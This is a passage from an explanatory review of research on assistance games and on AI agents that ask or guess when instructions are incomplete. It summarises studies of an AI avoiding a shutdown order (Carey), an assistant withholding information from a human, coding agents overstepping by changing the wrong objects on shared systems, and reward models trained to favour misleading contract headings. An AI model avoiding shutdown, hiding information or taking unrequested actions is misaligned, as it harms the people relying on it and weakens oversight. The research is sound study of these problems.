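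3. After the assistant has played, training compares the predictions with the real plan and the human's real moves. It also adjusts the network's suggested moves towards those that the search preferred.

The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses they hadn't used in training. A program trained to imitate people played the human:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or removed | Share built by the assistant |
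|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its lead didn't come from extra computation during the game. The best version of PPO received reward only for its own moves. The paper warns that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

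### Predicting the human player

All of this requires a program that behaves like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 games, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as their assistant. They then compared several ways of simulating a person, including these:

| Share of the house finished after | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
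|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |
| Program trained to earn reward (PPO) | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Program trained to imitate people | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |

The program trained for reward built much too fast and predicted people's moves poorly. The imitator predicted single moves well but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding search to the imitator brought it to about the right speed and made its predictions only slightly worse. The team used this version to train its final assistant.

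With this simulated human, the final assistant cut the human's work from 245 blocks to 179 and built 26 percent of the house. The team also trained a comparison assistant roughly as developers train chatbots, first to predict human moves and then to imitate the expert assistant. It saved the human only about four blocks. However, its training left out human feedback, which is part of the full training of a modern chatbot, and its expert data came from only nine games.

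In a later study, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove others like them.

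This is good evidence that an AI can act usefully on a goal it is still learning. But the participants had the plan in front of them, so they could see when a block was wrong. The baker has no such plan, and a bad clause may look fine to her.

### When the human model doesn't fit

An assistant trained with an unrealistic model of human behavior can fail with real people. In the Minecraft experiments, assistants trained with the two reward-seeking programs did worst when paired with other simulated humans. Those programs build almost perfectly, so the assistants trained with them had no experience with partners who hesitate or make mistakes.

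Laidlaw and colleagues could fix this with 18 recorded games because they knew exactly what the players were trying to build. Recordings of bakers reading contracts would be less useful without an error model to identify their mistakes. Language models may simulate people better, but GPT-4 had mixed results in the study by Li and colleagues.

### An AI that is sure of the wrong thing

Supporters of assistance games often argue that an AI has a reason to let people stop it when it is unsure what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) bases this reason on the AI knowing that its estimate of what the human wants may be wrong. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that signing a contract is worth 1 to the baker and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −1. Signing without asking her has an expected value of 0.2. If she can tell which it is and the AI lets her decide, the expected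 value is 0.6, because she would refuse the bad contract.

Like her answers to questions, her decision is worth less if it is unreliable. If she judges contracts correctly only 60 percent of the time, letting her decide is worth 0.2, the same as signing without asking. If she is less accurate than that, an AI that maximises expected value signs without asking her. That would be right if the AI's probabilities were justified, but she cannot check them.

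*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that chooses between an option worth 1 and an option worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's goal. The two values are equally likely. The human knows which is correct and tells the AI what to do, but there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI count the −50 as +54.

A faulty AI takes the risky option whatever she says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5 percent of cases she loses 50 as a result, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however she plays.

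Letting the human order the AI to shut down doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey. If programmers force it to obey that order, she can tell it to take the safe option and shut it down if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But when Carey lets the AI avoid the place where the shutdown order works, the faulty version does so. Rewarding the AI for shutting down either makes it always shut down or works only if avoiding the order carries a small penalty.

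Carey accepts that the earlier theorems hold if the AI's model of the reward and its prior are correct. But he objects that a shutdown button is for when something has gone wrong, and the model or the prior could be what is wrong.

The simplest way a prior can cause trouble is by leaving out the true goal. Suppose the AI starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the baker wants a fixed price, and each objection she makes is nine times as likely if she wants one than if she doesn't. After three objections the probability is 42 percent, and after four it is 87 percent. If the probability had started at zero, it would stay there whatever she said, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The AI would have to attribute her objections to something else, perhaps confusion about contracts.

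Being uncertain about other things doesn't help. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) sums up a related criticism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. This AI could be quite unsure which colour people prefer and still never doubt that it should make paperclips.

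One partial remedy is to have the AI follow the human's orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them. Carey replies that any such check catches some errors and misses others. Another is to give every possible goal some probability, but Carey points out that nobody can compute with all of them. An AI can also add goals to its list during the conversation. It could then recover from leaving out the fixed price, but only if it thinks of the fixed price when she objects.

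*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that being unsure which utility function the baker has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The difference may matter little for a flour contract, where a rough ranking of the options is probably enough. It matters more if the AI has to choose between things she can't weigh against each other, such as loyalty to an old friend and the survival of her bakery.

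### When the human can't see everything

In the original game, both players see the whole state of the world and each other's actions. A non-expert usually sees much less. The AI may have read every clause of a contract and searched a hundred others, while the baker reads a one-page summary. In a *partially observable* assistance game, each player may see only part of what is going on.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies when an assistant might leave the human less well informed. An action *interferes* with her observations if it gives her less information about the state of the world than some other action the assistant could have taken. Interference doesn't require bad intent. If the assistant knows that the baker tends to misread a harmless clause and would reject a good contract because of it, leaving the clause out of the summary raises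 the expected reward for both of them.

She would see the same summary if the AI had misunderstood her goal and the omitted clause could ruin her. She couldn't correct the AI in either case, because she wouldn't know the clause was there. A shared utility function therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI will be open with her. It could explain the clause, but an AI that maximised expected reward would do so only if it thought the explanation would work and was worth her time.

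### Games too large to solve exactly

General planning problems for two players with private information are extremely hard to compute. In an assistance game, only the human has private information, which is her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the search for the best pair of policies into a problem with a single planner. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is rational. In that paper's larger games, the human also taught the robot. These games were still far smaller than the Minecraft one, which AssistanceZero solves approximately, with no guarantee of finding the best policy.

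*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a special class of games in which the human can reveal her goal with her first move. Suppose a woman and her partner are building with blocks. She wants either a bridge or a tower, and either one can start with a red or a blue block. If she thought only about the building, she could pick either block. But if both know that she is teaching her partner what she wants, she can use red to mean a bridge, and her partner knows her goal at once. This works only if her partner interprets the choice as she intended.

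*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. Efficiency is measured by how far the two players' total reward falls short of what the best pair of policies would have earned. But one of the algorithms is for the human to follow, and a baker telling an assistant what she wants is unlikely to do that.

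### Assistance games with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training a chatbot in an assistance game. Each message would be a move, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. For a programming assistant, the goal could be a set of tests the finished program must pass. If the human couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would still gain by fixing bugs she hadn't noticed. Their experiments cover only Minecraft.

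The game can also guide an existing language model while it talks to a user. In the original game, the human's goal is fixed and comes from a known set. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead keeps a changing list of possible goals written in ordinary language. The method extracts goals from the conversation and uses simulated users to judge how likely each one is. The paper reports that this serves users' intentions better than methods that don't keep track of goals.

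Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built their value-of-information method on an assistance game too. After each message, a language model generates several guesses at what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then compares the value of asking a question with that of acting at once, by predicting how the user would answer the question or correct the action.

One test used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, where the user might ask for an omelette without mentioning that she avoids dairy milk. Given a few examples of other users, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the hidden preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The method even did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

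The method looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that would lead to a better one. In the kitchen, it also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't begin with the steps that suited every likely preference and ask about the rest later. The users were simulated. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, human annotators and the simulated user agreed in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say trials with real users are an important next step.

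## Whether agents ask or guess when instructions are incomplete

An AI in an assistance game weighs asking against acting. The assistants people use today are language models trained in other ways, so researchers have to test what they do with an incomplete request. In everyday conversation they rarely ask, even about very vague requests, but a wrong guess there often wastes only a few seconds. *Coding agents*, which are language models that edit files and run commands until they consider a task finished, can do more damage. Developers call the program that carries out an agent's commands the *harness*.

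### What people leave out

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the user's first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52 percent from the project itself, and the rest had to come from the user.

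Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, measured what such omissions cost when the AI can't ask. They collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites, such as "How do I remove this?" next to a photo of a ceiling fitting. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to spell out what the writer had left to the picture, and three people checked the rewrites. Another model scored the answers against checklists based on human answers. The researchers ran 45 models on the original questions and six on both versions, including these:

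| Model | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

The smallest model gained the most from rewriting, which fits the idea that more capable models are better at guessing what people mean. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions to about 55.6 percent, two points below its score on the rewritten questions without search. Choi and colleagues conclude that search can't make up for what users leave out, but a two-point difference is weak evidence for that.

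The rewrites also added details that the model would otherwise have had to work out. One person asked whether there were more baby dragons than the three in a screenshot, and the rewrite named the game and the quest, both of which the person presumably knew. The scores don't show how current models do on typical questions, because the models tested date from 2025 and the researchers had removed questions that earlier models answered easily. The wording of the questions is genuine, though, which is rare in this research.

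### Noticing the gap

Suppose the baker has three out-of-date price lists on her computer, and the cafés still order from one of them. She tells an agent to delete "the old one". The agent has a one in three chance of guessing which list she means, and she could tell it in seconds if it asked.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 tasks of this kind from the routine work of running software, such as deleting old versions of code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. For each one they wrote a complete instruction, then swapped phrases to make 31 variants. The variants differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its object, and whether they place the work on a contained system or a shared one, where mistakes spread to other people. The files,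 tools and correct action stay the same.

The agents could run any command without permission. The test, called UnderspecBench, has no simulated user, and it counts a question as one way of not acting. These are shares of all runs:

| Model and harness | Did the right thing and nothing else | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
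| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. Every combination overstepped more often than it got the task exactly right. In runs where the agent acted at all, it overstepped 56 to 68 percent of the time.

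Safety depended most on how precisely the instruction identified the object. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9 percent were safe when the instruction named a unique object, compared with 8.6 percent when it used a phrase like "the old one". Agents asked more often as the object became vaguer, but when the action became vaguer, they asked more often only up to a point. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 63 percent of runs at the second-vaguest level and 50 percent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see several candidates has an obvious question to ask, while an agent given a very vague aim has nothing definite to ask about.

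Even when the instruction named a unique object, about a third of the runs in which the agent acted went wrong, so vagueness about the object doesn't explain every failure. Many of those instructions were still vague about the action.

The most worrying result is that the agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0 percent of runs) as on contained ones (65.5 percent), even though mistakes on shared systems can do more harm. If an agent is 90 percent sure which price list the baker means, asking her prevents an expected 0.1 units of harm when a mistake would do 1 unit, and 10 units when it would do 100. The agents should therefore have asked much more readily on shared systems. However, only the wording of the instruction signalled the danger, and it had only two levels, so a stronger warning might have had more effect.

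How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect the reason is that OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking, but they didn't test this. The models tested are small or fairly old, so the current leading ones may behave differently.

The usual safeguard is to have the user approve each command, but Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of these prompts. The agent is also asking whether it may run a command, not which price list the baker meant. If she can't read the command, the agent learns hardly anything about what she wants from her approval.

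### Asking about the right thing

In UnderspecBench, the agents decided for themselves whether to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructed its agents to clarify the task, so its results measure skill at asking more than willingness to ask. Its 100 tasks come from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and each client had paid at least $4,000.

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of project materials.
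2. It questions a simulated client for as long as it likes. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, with the complete requirements in its prompt, and a second copy of Luna checks each reply before the agent sees it.
3. When the agent ends the conversation, the researchers continue it in two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the software with no further contact. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, 512 of them over all the tasks.

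The agent completes a task only if its software passes every test.

| Model | Tasks completed | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

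With 100 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about nine or ten points either way, so the order of the top few models could easily change.

Two of the models also did the tasks without any questions, and with the complete requirements from the start:

| | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

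Asking questions helped the agents a lot. But giving them the complete requirements raised their scores by another 26 to 32 points, so they had failed to obtain or use much of what the client knew. Even with all the requirements, they failed 25 to 29 percent of the tasks because of problems building the software.

The agents often stopped asking too soon. They could ask any number of questions, but when they ended the conversation, the client had fully stated only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The client may have partly stated some of the others. Once the client had fully stated a requirement, the agents got it wrong only 3 to 6 percent of the time and described it incompletely another 2 to 15 percent of the time.

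The agents inferred many of the other requirements correctly. Luna's software met 82.7 percent of the individual requirements, but a typical task has about five, and missing one fails the task. If failures were independent, Luna would meet all five 39 percent of the time. It did somewhat better, at 49 percent. Luna would be much less likely to meet every requirement on a longer list, such as the 40 choices in the baker's letter.

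An agent that never learns a requirement may have overlooked the gap or asked about it badly. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) come closer to separating these faults. They used GPT-4o to make three incomplete versions of each of 750 programming exercises, by removing the goal, removing a technical condition or replacing a precise word with a vague one. A fixed script played the user. The eleven models, mostly from 2025, were told to seek clarification.

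In their first reply, the models' questions covered 77 to 87 percent of the main points a user would have to settle, but identified only 54 to 66 percent of the missing technical conditions. The models usually detected that something was missing, but were less likely to identify exactly what it was. Over a whole conversation, they recovered between 39 and 95 percent of the missing conditions, depending on the model. GPT5-Coder did best, asking several things at once and needing about 1.5 turns per recovered condition. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64 percent and needed 2.4 turns per condition, often because it found only after one answer that it needed another.

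In a separate test where GPT-4o could not ask questions, it wrote correct programs for 89 percent of the clear exercises and 9 percent of the incomplete ones. Among the incomplete exercises, it got 6.7 percent right when the wording was vague, 9.8 percent when goals were missing and 10.4 percent when conditions were missing. These differences could easily be chance, since the percentages match 11, 16 and 17 correct programs out of 164, the number of exercises in one of the source collections.

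Vague words may still be the harder case for a non-expert. If the baker leaves out the price, the agent can see that it is missing from the contract. But if she asks for a "fixed price" and means one that must never change, the request looks complete.

### Using the answer

An agent can ask a good question, get a correct answer, and still produce a worse result. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking questions helps a model write formal specifications. A formal specification states, in a language a computer can check, which inputs a program accepts and what must be true of its output. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, it could require that the list isn't empty, that the output is in the list, and that nothing in the list is larger.

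Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a short description of each program and could ask up to 3 or up to 10 questions. Another copy of Sonnet 4.6 played the developer. It could see the reference solution and tests, but could answer only what the questioner had asked, in ordinary English. The questioner then wrote a fuller description, and a model translated that into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The table gives the share of 189 specifications that were valid Lean and correct:

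| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

None of the eight changes is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, though the change for GPT-5.6 came close. The larger budget did not improve results overall, even though the questioner asked an average of about seven questions instead of fewer than three.

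Sonnet 4.6 may have lost some of the benefit of asking questions because it then wrote valid Lean for fewer tasks. It did so for 162 tasks without questions, 147 with the smaller budget and 145 with the larger one. The share of valid specifications that were correct rose from 70 percent without questions to 74 percent with the smaller budget and 73 percent with the larger. The answers may well have given the model useful information while making the description harder to translate. However, the valid specifications cover different tasks in each case, and the rise could also be due to chance.

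The contrast with SWE-Clar is probably due to how much information the requests left out. The models could write about 60 percent of the specifications without asking anything, so most of the descriptions already contained what they needed. The freelance requests didn't, and the two models tested without questions completed only 5 or 6 percent of those tasks. Questions help most when the AI can't work out the answer by itself, as the value-of-information formula predicts. A long interview about a nearly complete request gives the AI more text to handle and little new information.

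In the freelance tasks, agents also built software that failed tests for requirements they had explained correctly. This happened for 6 to 8 percent of all requirements. In one case, Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should cause an error, but its program converted the data into an acceptable form before checking it. Similarly, an AI might correctly tell the baker that she wants a fixed price, then give her a contract with an adjustment clause.

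### Asking before or during the work

It seems natural to let an agent ask whenever a question arises, since some gaps appear only once the work is under way. In a further SWE-Clar experiment, this made things worse. The same two models either asked all their questions before they began coding or could keep asking as they worked:

| | Questions before coding only | Questions at any time |
|---|---|---|
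| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 13% |

They also understood what the client wanted less well, scoring 13 and 22 points lower on the questions about requirements. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with what the client said later. An agent that can ask later may also start coding too early. Both models are among the weakest in the main comparison, so a better one might use the extra freedom well.

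Asking early can also miss some requirements. In the original Upwork conversations, 69 percent of the requirements missing from the first request appeared in the first quarter of the exchange, counted by elapsed time. The other 31 percent came later, perhaps because some clients needed to see a version of the software before they knew what to ask for.

### When the user doesn't know either

In the work described so far, someone knew the answer to every question. In TiGanEval, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the user doesn't know part of what the task requires. In their example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that the first attempt usually did charge the customer and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does what the owner asks will charge people twice.

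Each of the 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks has five requirements. The first instruction covers at most two of them, and none in 39 percent of the tasks. The agent can work out the rest from the project's files and records or by running experiments. It can also question a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6-Terra, who knows only part of what the task requires. If the work falls short, the user sees a consequence, such as a customer angry about being charged twice, and revises the instruction. The agent can submit its work up to four times.

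The researchers also gave agents the complete instruction. In another version, they told agents to follow the partial one to the letter. The table shows the share of tasks in which the work met all five requirements:

| Model | Complete instruction | Partial, to the letter, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, by the fourth try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
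| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.1% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

The third column of figures shows the results when the researchers told the agents to treat the instruction as evidence of what the task needed, much as inverse reward design treats a stated reward. This helped every model in the table, but all of them still did far worse than with the complete instruction. Having an agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate for any of the three models tested this way.

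After the user complained, the eight strongest models fixed 45 percent of the reported problems at the next attempt and 15 percent at the one after, and left 40 percent unfixed in both. Yet with the complete instruction, the same models met 84 percent of the requirements behind those unfixed problems. A complaint describes one bad result, and the agents often repaired that result without finding the rule behind it. If the baker complains that one delivery cost too much, an agent could correct that bill and leave the clause in place.

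Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. In 10, it accepted the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. The last group matters most for non-experts, who have more mistaken beliefs.

The agents also closed less of the gap on research tasks than on software tasks. A program that breaks a hidden requirement often produces a visible error, but a study without a proper control group still runs without one. Writing is more like the research tasks, because no error message appears when a retirement speech tells the wrong story about the firm.

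Agents in UnderspecBench got into trouble by inferring the missing part of an instruction from whatever they found nearby. Agents score well in TiGanEval by making that kind of inference, but there human reviewers had checked that the evidence pointed to a single required behaviour. In UnderspecBench's operations tasks, "the old one" could match several objects. An agent should therefore look first, and ask if more than one candidate is left. The baker's agent could rule out two of the price lists if her email showed which one the cafés used last week. If it found nothing, it should ask her.

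### Mistakes that later work relies on

A wrong guess that goes unnoticed can also affect later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 series of 20 programming requests each, based on the history of 140 real projects. Each request starts a new conversation, using the code left by the previous one, and nobody tells the agent whether its earlier work was right. The requests are meant to be complete, so the study tests whether agents notice their own errors, not whether they ask for missing details.

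The models completed about 95 percent of the requests when they did them one at a time, but on average only 51 percent of the series. A large drop is expected, because an agent that gets each request right 95 percent of the time, independently, gets 20 in a row right only 36 percent of the time. The models got 20 in a row right 39 percent of the time. The 51 percent also includes series in which the agent repaired its mistakes by the end.

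The more interesting result is how earlier failures affect the next request. This is how often three of the models succeeded:

| Earlier requests still failing | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |

The decline is partly because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But when agents tried the same requests on the developers' own code, their failure rate was 9 to 19 points lower.

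A second AI is not a reliable checker. When the ten models reviewed finished code, their verdicts were right only 53 percent of the time. The lenient models accepted at least 77 percent of the wrong programs, and the strict models rejected at least 41 percent of the correct programs.

Telling the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair its work, raised the completion rate from 51 to 59 percent. For the two models that faced repeated rejections, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. In the experiment, hidden tests caught every failure immediately. Cuadron and Gupta argue that anyone who runs the result can tell that something is wrong without knowing what. That may be true of a program that crashes, but the baker could use her contract for a year before grain prices rose and she found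 the clause.

### Clients who always know the answer

The tests differ a good deal in who answers the agent's questions:

| Test | Who answers | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Clar | GPT-5.6 Luna, with a checker | The complete requirements |
| ClarEval | A fixed script | The details removed from the exercise |
| Eliciting Specifications | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The reference solution and the tests |
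| TiGanEval | GPT-5.6-Terra | Part of the requirements, plus the consequences of failed work |
| UnderspecBench | Nobody | – |

In the first three, the client has every answer the agent could need. A non-expert is more like the client in TiGanEval, but even that client reliably learns of a consequence when the work falls short.

Simulated clients make mistakes even when they are given the answers. In SWE-Clar, the checker sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies for revision. About 300 of the 561 were wrong, which is 7 percent of all drafts, and the checker may have missed other errors. After revision, about 58 of the 561 were still wrong or had become wrong. A real client has nobody to check her replies before the agent acts on them. If she gets one answer in ten wrong and her errors are independent, she has a 59 percent chance of answering five questions all correctly.

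A simulated client can also be less helpful than a real one. The SWE-Clar client answers only what the agent asks, so an agent that doesn't ask about refunds may never hear of them. A real client might mention that refunds caused her trouble last year, or notice from the questions that the agent has misunderstood her business. The share of requirements that agents fully drew out therefore depends partly on how the client behaves.

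These studies checked only some aspects of realism. Two experts rated 50 of the ClarEval requests about as natural as real questions from a programmers' website, but this check didn't cover the scripted replies. In TiGanEval, 96 percent of 150 regenerated messages conveyed exactly what the user was supposed to know at that point. This shows that the simulation follows its instructions well, but not that real shop owners would react the same way. Outside programming, the picture study tested its trained model with both simulated users and real people, but it used different measures for the two, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit was lost with real people.

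Allaham and colleagues say their simulated developer may be more precise and consistent than an ordinary one. They propose hiding parts of the reference from it and adding omissions, uncertainty and contradictions to its answers, to see how quickly the results get worse. This would take fairly little work, but researchers would still have to watch real non-experts answer an agent's questions to choose realistic amounts of each.

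## Learning the goal from the human's judgments of finished work

A person who can't answer an agent's questions may still be able to judge what it produces. The daughter may not know how to describe the speech she wants, but after reading two drafts she can say which one she would rather give. In the comments under Wentworth's essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), one reader lists things that were hard to make but easy to check, such as the iPhone and the Moon landing. The same reader says the hopelessly vague clients in a comedy sketch would probably know what they wanted when they saw it.

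Developers rely on this ability when they train a model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People judge the model's outputs, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters often see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. The reward model gives each output a score *r*, and a formula named after Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

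P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the error model from the photo example, with two options and β set to 1.

Suppose the reward model scores a funny speech at 1.5 and a solemn one at 0.5. It predicts that a rater will prefer the funny speech with probability 0.73. If the rater does, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater picks the solemn speech, training narrows the gap by nearly three times as much, because the model gave that choice a lower probability. After many comparisons, the prediction settles near the share of raters who chose the funny speech. If 75 out of 100 choose it, the gap ends up at about 1.1.

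The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that unlimited comparisons would determine the scores except for a constant added to all of them, provided the raters see everything that happened and make mistakes exactly as the formula assumes.

Developers use the reward model because it can score speeches that no rater has read. The language model writes many speeches, the reward model scores them, and a method such as PPO makes high-scoring speeches more likely. This also favours speeches that score well only because the reward model overrates them.

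### What an average hides

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters always choose funny speeches and the other 40 always choose solemn ones. The reward model learns to score funny speeches about 0.41 higher. It would learn the same gap if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each picked the funny speech 60 percent of the time. Training pushes the speech-writing model towards funny speeches in both cases, even though a funny speech would be wrong for 40 percent of users in the first case and would suit almost anyone in the second.

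The average can also hide how much people care. Jokes might ruin the speech for the 40 raters, while the other 60 would hardly miss them. A solemn speech would then be the better choice for an unknown user, but the speech with jokes would still win because each rater has only one vote.

The damage is limited because the reward model scores a speech together with the request. If the daughter writes that her father hates jokes, a good reward model will score a solemn speech higher. The averages determine only what she leaves unspecified, but when she specifies little, that is most of the speech.

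Some votes may not express a preference at all. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. In an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people compared unfamiliar texts and failed to notice 91 percent of the times the experimenter secretly swapped their choices. Wu also deliberately corrupted training labels, and the reward signal fell by half only once between a sixth and a third of them were wrong. That is fairly reassuring, but the usual accuracy measure hardly changed, so developers who relied on it could miss the damage.

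### Learning from a user's edits

Edits avoid the averaging because they come from the one person whose goal matters. They can also convey much more than the single bit a comparison provides. Suppose the AI drafts the baker's letter to the mill and has a 90 percent chance of getting each of the 40 choices right. If she corrects every wrong choice and leaves the others alone, her edits convey, on average, all 18.8 bits that the AI was missing.

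The choices she leaves alone are harder to interpret. If she corrects only half of the wrong choices, an untouched choice has a 95 percent chance of being right, up from 90. If she never notices mistakes of a certain kind, the chance stays at 90 percent, however many drafts she reads. An AI that treats every untouched sentence as approved would still become more certain of it with each draft. The baker is more likely to overlook a mistake in a price clause than one in the greeting.

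Her changes are ambiguous too. If she replaces "Dear Mr Hill" with "Dear Tom", she may want first names in every letter, or only in letters to old friends. The AI could write down the rule it has inferred, such as "Use first names with suppliers she has known for years", and let her correct it. People also tend to repair the draft in front of them, so the baker may soften a few words in a stern letter when she would have preferred a friendly one from the start.

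### How a misjudged contract becomes a wrong goal

The baker may be unable to tell whether a contract achieves her goal, and the AI may be wrong about what that goal is. Either problem is manageable by itself. An AI that knows she needs a predictable price can write her a good contract even if she can't judge it. And if she could judge contracts, she would reject one written for the wrong goal, and the AI could learn from that.

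The two problems are worse together, because the AI then uses her mistaken judgments to correct its idea of her goal. Suppose, as before, that it assigns a 60 percent chance that she wants the lowest average price and a 40 percent chance that she wants a predictable one. It shows her two contracts. In one, the price can never change. The other is cheaper and is headed "Fixed price", but has an adjustment clause on page nine. She wants a predictable price, thinks both contracts offer one, and picks the cheaper one. If the AI uses the error model from the photo example, it raises the chance that she wants the lowest average price to 92 percent. Its next draft may protect her even less while appealing to her even more.

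A reward model trained on many customers' judgments would learn this as a general rule. If most small-business owners like the heading and overlook the clause, the reward model would raise the score for the heading and not lower it for the clause. Training another model on those scores would encourage it to write the heading but not to leave out the clause.

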